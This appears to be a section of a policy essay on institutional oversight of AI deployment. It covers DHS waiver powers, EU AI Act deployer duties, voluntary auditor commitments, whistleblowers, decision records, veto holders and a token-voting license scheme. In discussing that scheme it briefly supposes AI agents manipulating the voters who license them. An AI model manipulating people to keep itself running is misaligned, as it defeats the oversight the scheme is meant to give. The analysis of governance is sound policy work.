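FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a DHS directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its ban on improper large-scale monitoring of individuals and its bans on other uses. Also in September, the department's immigration enforcement agency awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. The agency said it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

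Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy. OMB's reporting duties still apply to its own minimum practices, but they don't obviously apply to a ban the department wrote for itself. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) find in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department has failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards, so the public might not learn of a waiver for a long time.

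Cost-cutting can also undo a safeguard that an agency adopted in good faith. An IT official at the Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the expected savings come from dismissing the people meant to oversee the system, an assessment that lists those savings next to the oversight plan could expose the conflict early.

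### Europe's duties for deployers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers private companies as well as public bodies. It places most of the testing burden on the provider that sells a high-risk system, but Articles 26 and 27 create duties for the deployer that uses it.

| | M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | US federal agencies | Public and private deployers |
| What triggers the duties | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | The use is on a list, for example hiring or credit scoring, or the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products |
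| Evidence the deployer produces before use | Tests and an impact assessment with expected savings | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights, from public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Who sees it | A reviewer inside the agency; OMB on request | A national supervisory authority receives the results |
| When the deployer must stop | The system does not comply, or the agency cannot reduce its risks properly | The deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk |
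| Main ways out | Reclassification, waivers, pilots | The provider shows that a listed system poses no significant risk |
| Start date | April 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

European deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that breaks these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

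The American form is better for detecting a decision driven by savings, because a European deployer does not have to record how much it expects to save. However, the European assessment goes to an outside authority, which can question it. Combining the two would be stronger than using either alone. In both systems, an assessment can become a formality, since a consultant can write a plausible account of the risks after managers have already announced the deployment.

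Nobody yet knows how well the European duties work. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since that month, had postponed them. The duties for listed uses such as hiring now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028. European deployers could use the delay to prepare properly or to install systems that will be expensive to remove.

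### Outside auditors for AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that, according to the White House, the companies would implement the accord by forming internal safety teams and hiring outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

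An outside auditor could reveal whether a company had followed its own safety framework, which nobody outside OpenAI could determine when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex. But the accord repeats much of what went wrong in Gujarat. The companies hire their own auditors, and they are due to do so a month before minimum auditing standards exist. That order may be harmless, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works, but it lets a company choose its auditor before anyone knows how demanding the audit will be. And because the commitments are voluntary, a company could decide for itself how to respond to a damning report.

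Secrecy could make all this hard to judge. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August, before the accord, that many details of the process the White House and the companies were developing remained confidential. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for breaking into a model's servers, but they don't apply to the auditor's name, who pays the fee, or whether the company passed.

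Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

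Two parts of this proposal address weaknesses that appeared in earlier cases. Evaluators inside a company can see results before managers decide which ones to release, so managers would find it harder to leave an unfavorable report in draft. A power to block training would also take the final decision away from the organization that profits from going ahead. The waiting period is useful only if someone can act during it. France's evaluation committee, for example, delivered its report on time but had no power over what happened next.

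David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in December. The worry is that large companies can shape a regulator's rules to suit themselves and burden smaller rivals. That suspicion is fair for any chief executive who asks for regulation, and Anthropic, which dropped its own commitment to pause in February, would be among the companies best able to afford compliance. But dropping the commitment is also consistent with Amodei's case for a law, because a company that won't stop alone may sincerely want a rule that stops everyone. The dispute depends on details such as who appoints the evaluators and whether the duties apply only above a high threshold of capability. If Anthropic were aiming for capture, it would have little reason to want an evaluator it could not choose or dismiss.

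### Employees who report what they know

Auditors and inspectors have to know what to ask for, but employees often already know what happened. They can reveal that managers received a bad result and kept it to themselves, which is the most telling sign that organizational motives drove the decision.

The law protects some whistleblowers. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The EU's AI Act extends Europe's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. But SB 53 does not list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so it might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, even if their account is right.

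Protecting employees from punishment doesn't guarantee that anyone will consider their complaints. The compliance officer Colleen Taylor took her objections to Robodebt as far as the head of the department, and the scheme continued for almost three more years. A reporting line can easily become a formality if the company publishes the number of calls but sends each complaint to the manager whose project it concerns. It would be better to send complaints about safety evidence to someone outside that chain of command who has to answer in writing by a fixed date.

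### Written reasons for a deployment

The success of several investigations into such decisions depended on internal records. The Robodebt inquiries had draft briefs and emails, while the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get comparable records.

American federal agencies must already document their decisions by law. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how this duty applies when staff use AI. Whether an AI-generated text is an official record depends on its use, for example whether the agency relied on it in a decision or circulated it. Agencies may destroy those records that are "transitory" when they no longer need them, and those that are "intermediary" once they have created the next record.

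Deleting drafts is sensible for meeting summaries, but for a risk assessment it could remove the best evidence. In the Robodebt case, officials deleted "averaging" from a draft brief, and anyone who had seen only the final version would have missed that revealing edit. Agencies could preserve such evidence by keeping every draft of a deployment assessment for as long as the system is in use.

The timing of a record matters even more than its completeness, because an organization can easily write good reasons for a decision it has already made. A useful record would be dated and written before the organization signs a contract or books the savings. It would state how much the organization expects to gain, what it would cost to withdraw, and which test result would make it do so. If Birch, the hypothetical electricity supplier, had filled in such a record before signing in January, it would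 have listed four million dollars in expected savings and left the test results blank. Its directors would have seen this gap before signing, though they might still have gone ahead.

The entry about what would stop the project is the most important, because it makes the organization answer the counterfactual test in advance instead of leaving an investigator to infer the answer years later. Managers could get around this by naming a result so terrible that it will never occur, so someone independent would have to approve the threshold.

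### A named person who can stop the system

A threshold has no effect unless someone enforces it. The EU's AI Act and M-25-21 both give roles to identifiable people. Under M-25-21, the US official who signs the assessment accepts the risk, while the AI Act requires the overseer to have enough authority to oversee the system in use.

A veto is real only if the person who holds it can see the evidence directly, halt the system without permission, and keep their job and bonus after doing so. Alder's head of customer safety had used the veto once before, which is much better evidence of real power than a job description. A veto that has never been used could mean that every project was safe, so an evaluator should also look for delays, redesigns and refusals to sign. If there are none across many risky projects, the veto probably has no real force. An organization could also give the title to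 a junior employee so that it has someone to blame.

Could people outside the organization hold the switch? Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, set out a mathematical scheme for doing this with AI agents. In each period, verified people who benefit from an agent contribute tokens in its favor, and people whom it harms contribute tokens against it. The scheme calculates each side's support from its contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on:

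support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

This gives more weight to broad support. Five supporters who contribute 4 tokens each produce a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who contributes 36 produces only 36, despite contributing more than the five supporters combined. If the supporters lead by a large enough margin, the computer chips receive a signed license for a limited amount of computing. The agent can't run without the license, so the deployer cannot ignore the vote. The margin needed to start an agent is at least as large as the margin needed to keep it running, and no amount of support lets the agent exceed a safety limit that outsiders certify.

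The scheme is purely theoretical. Chandra and colleagues restrict it to agents with a definable community of users and reversible effects, and they don't fully solve the problem of agents manipulating voters. They also acknowledge that companies may have no commercial reason to adopt it, so a regulator might have to require it. The scheme can also let a large group with a slight preference outvote a small group that is seriously harmed. If 100 people who find an agent slightly convenient give 1 token each, their side scores 10,000. If five people whom it seriously harms give 100 tokens each, their side scores 2,500. Many of the victims in the earlier cases belonged to small groups like this and would have had to rely on the safety ceiling.

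### Does more regulation mean less control?

Each instrument described so far adds something, such as a reviewer, a form, an officer, or a license. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) warns that such additions can leave an organization with less control over its AI than before. In Frimpong's view, the growth of formal structures itself weakens practice, which is a stronger claim than decoupling.

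Frimpong describes four ways this could happen. Responsibility fragments when a bank spreads a lending model across technology, legal, compliance and data teams, and none of them owns the decision. Organizations add symbolic structures, such as ethics committees without a veto. Vendors gain control because the organization buys both its models and its compliance tools from them, but the organization stays accountable for the results. Finally, managers hesitate in an emergency because they fear liability or don't know who may act.

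The paper turns these into four propositions and adds two more: that the effect is greatest where formal structures grow without anyone gaining real authority, and that complex systems, dependence on vendors and weak internal authority make it worse. Frimpong describes all six as exploratory and presents no data to test them. Frimpong doesn't oppose regulation, and recommends clear ownership, a concentrated veto, access to technical information and stronger rights to audit vendors.

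Parts of this argument seem right. Most American hospitals that use predictive AI make several groups responsible for evaluating it, and many officials handled Robodebt, each assuming that someone else had checked the law. But these examples show only that extra structures can fail to help. Nobody has shown that the organizations had more control before the structures were added, which an inversion would require.

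Evidence from pollution control suggests the opposite. After Gujarat's regulator made its audit system stricter, plants polluted less. American facilities under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep their promises. In both cases the improvement came from outsiders who could check the facts, not from committees inside the company, and in Gujarat the regulator could also impose penalties. Frimpong could accept this, since the hypothesis mainly concerns internal procedures in organizations that depend on complex technology. If so, the hypothesis is about which regulation to choose and gives little reason to want less regulation.

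The recommendation to concentrate veto power in one person should also address who appoints that person and what they are rewarded for, because a single decision-maker can quickly allow a deployment as well as block it. DHS, for example, has concentrated authority in one chief AI officer, who can now lift the department's bans.

Researchers could use Europe's postponement to test Frimpong's hypothesis. They could measure how long companies take to withdraw a high-risk system after learning of a serious fault, both before December 2027 and once the duties apply. They would need a comparison group of similar systems outside the Act. If companies with new duties become slower relative to the others, that would support the hypothesis. If their speed doesn't change, that would look more like ordinary decoupling.
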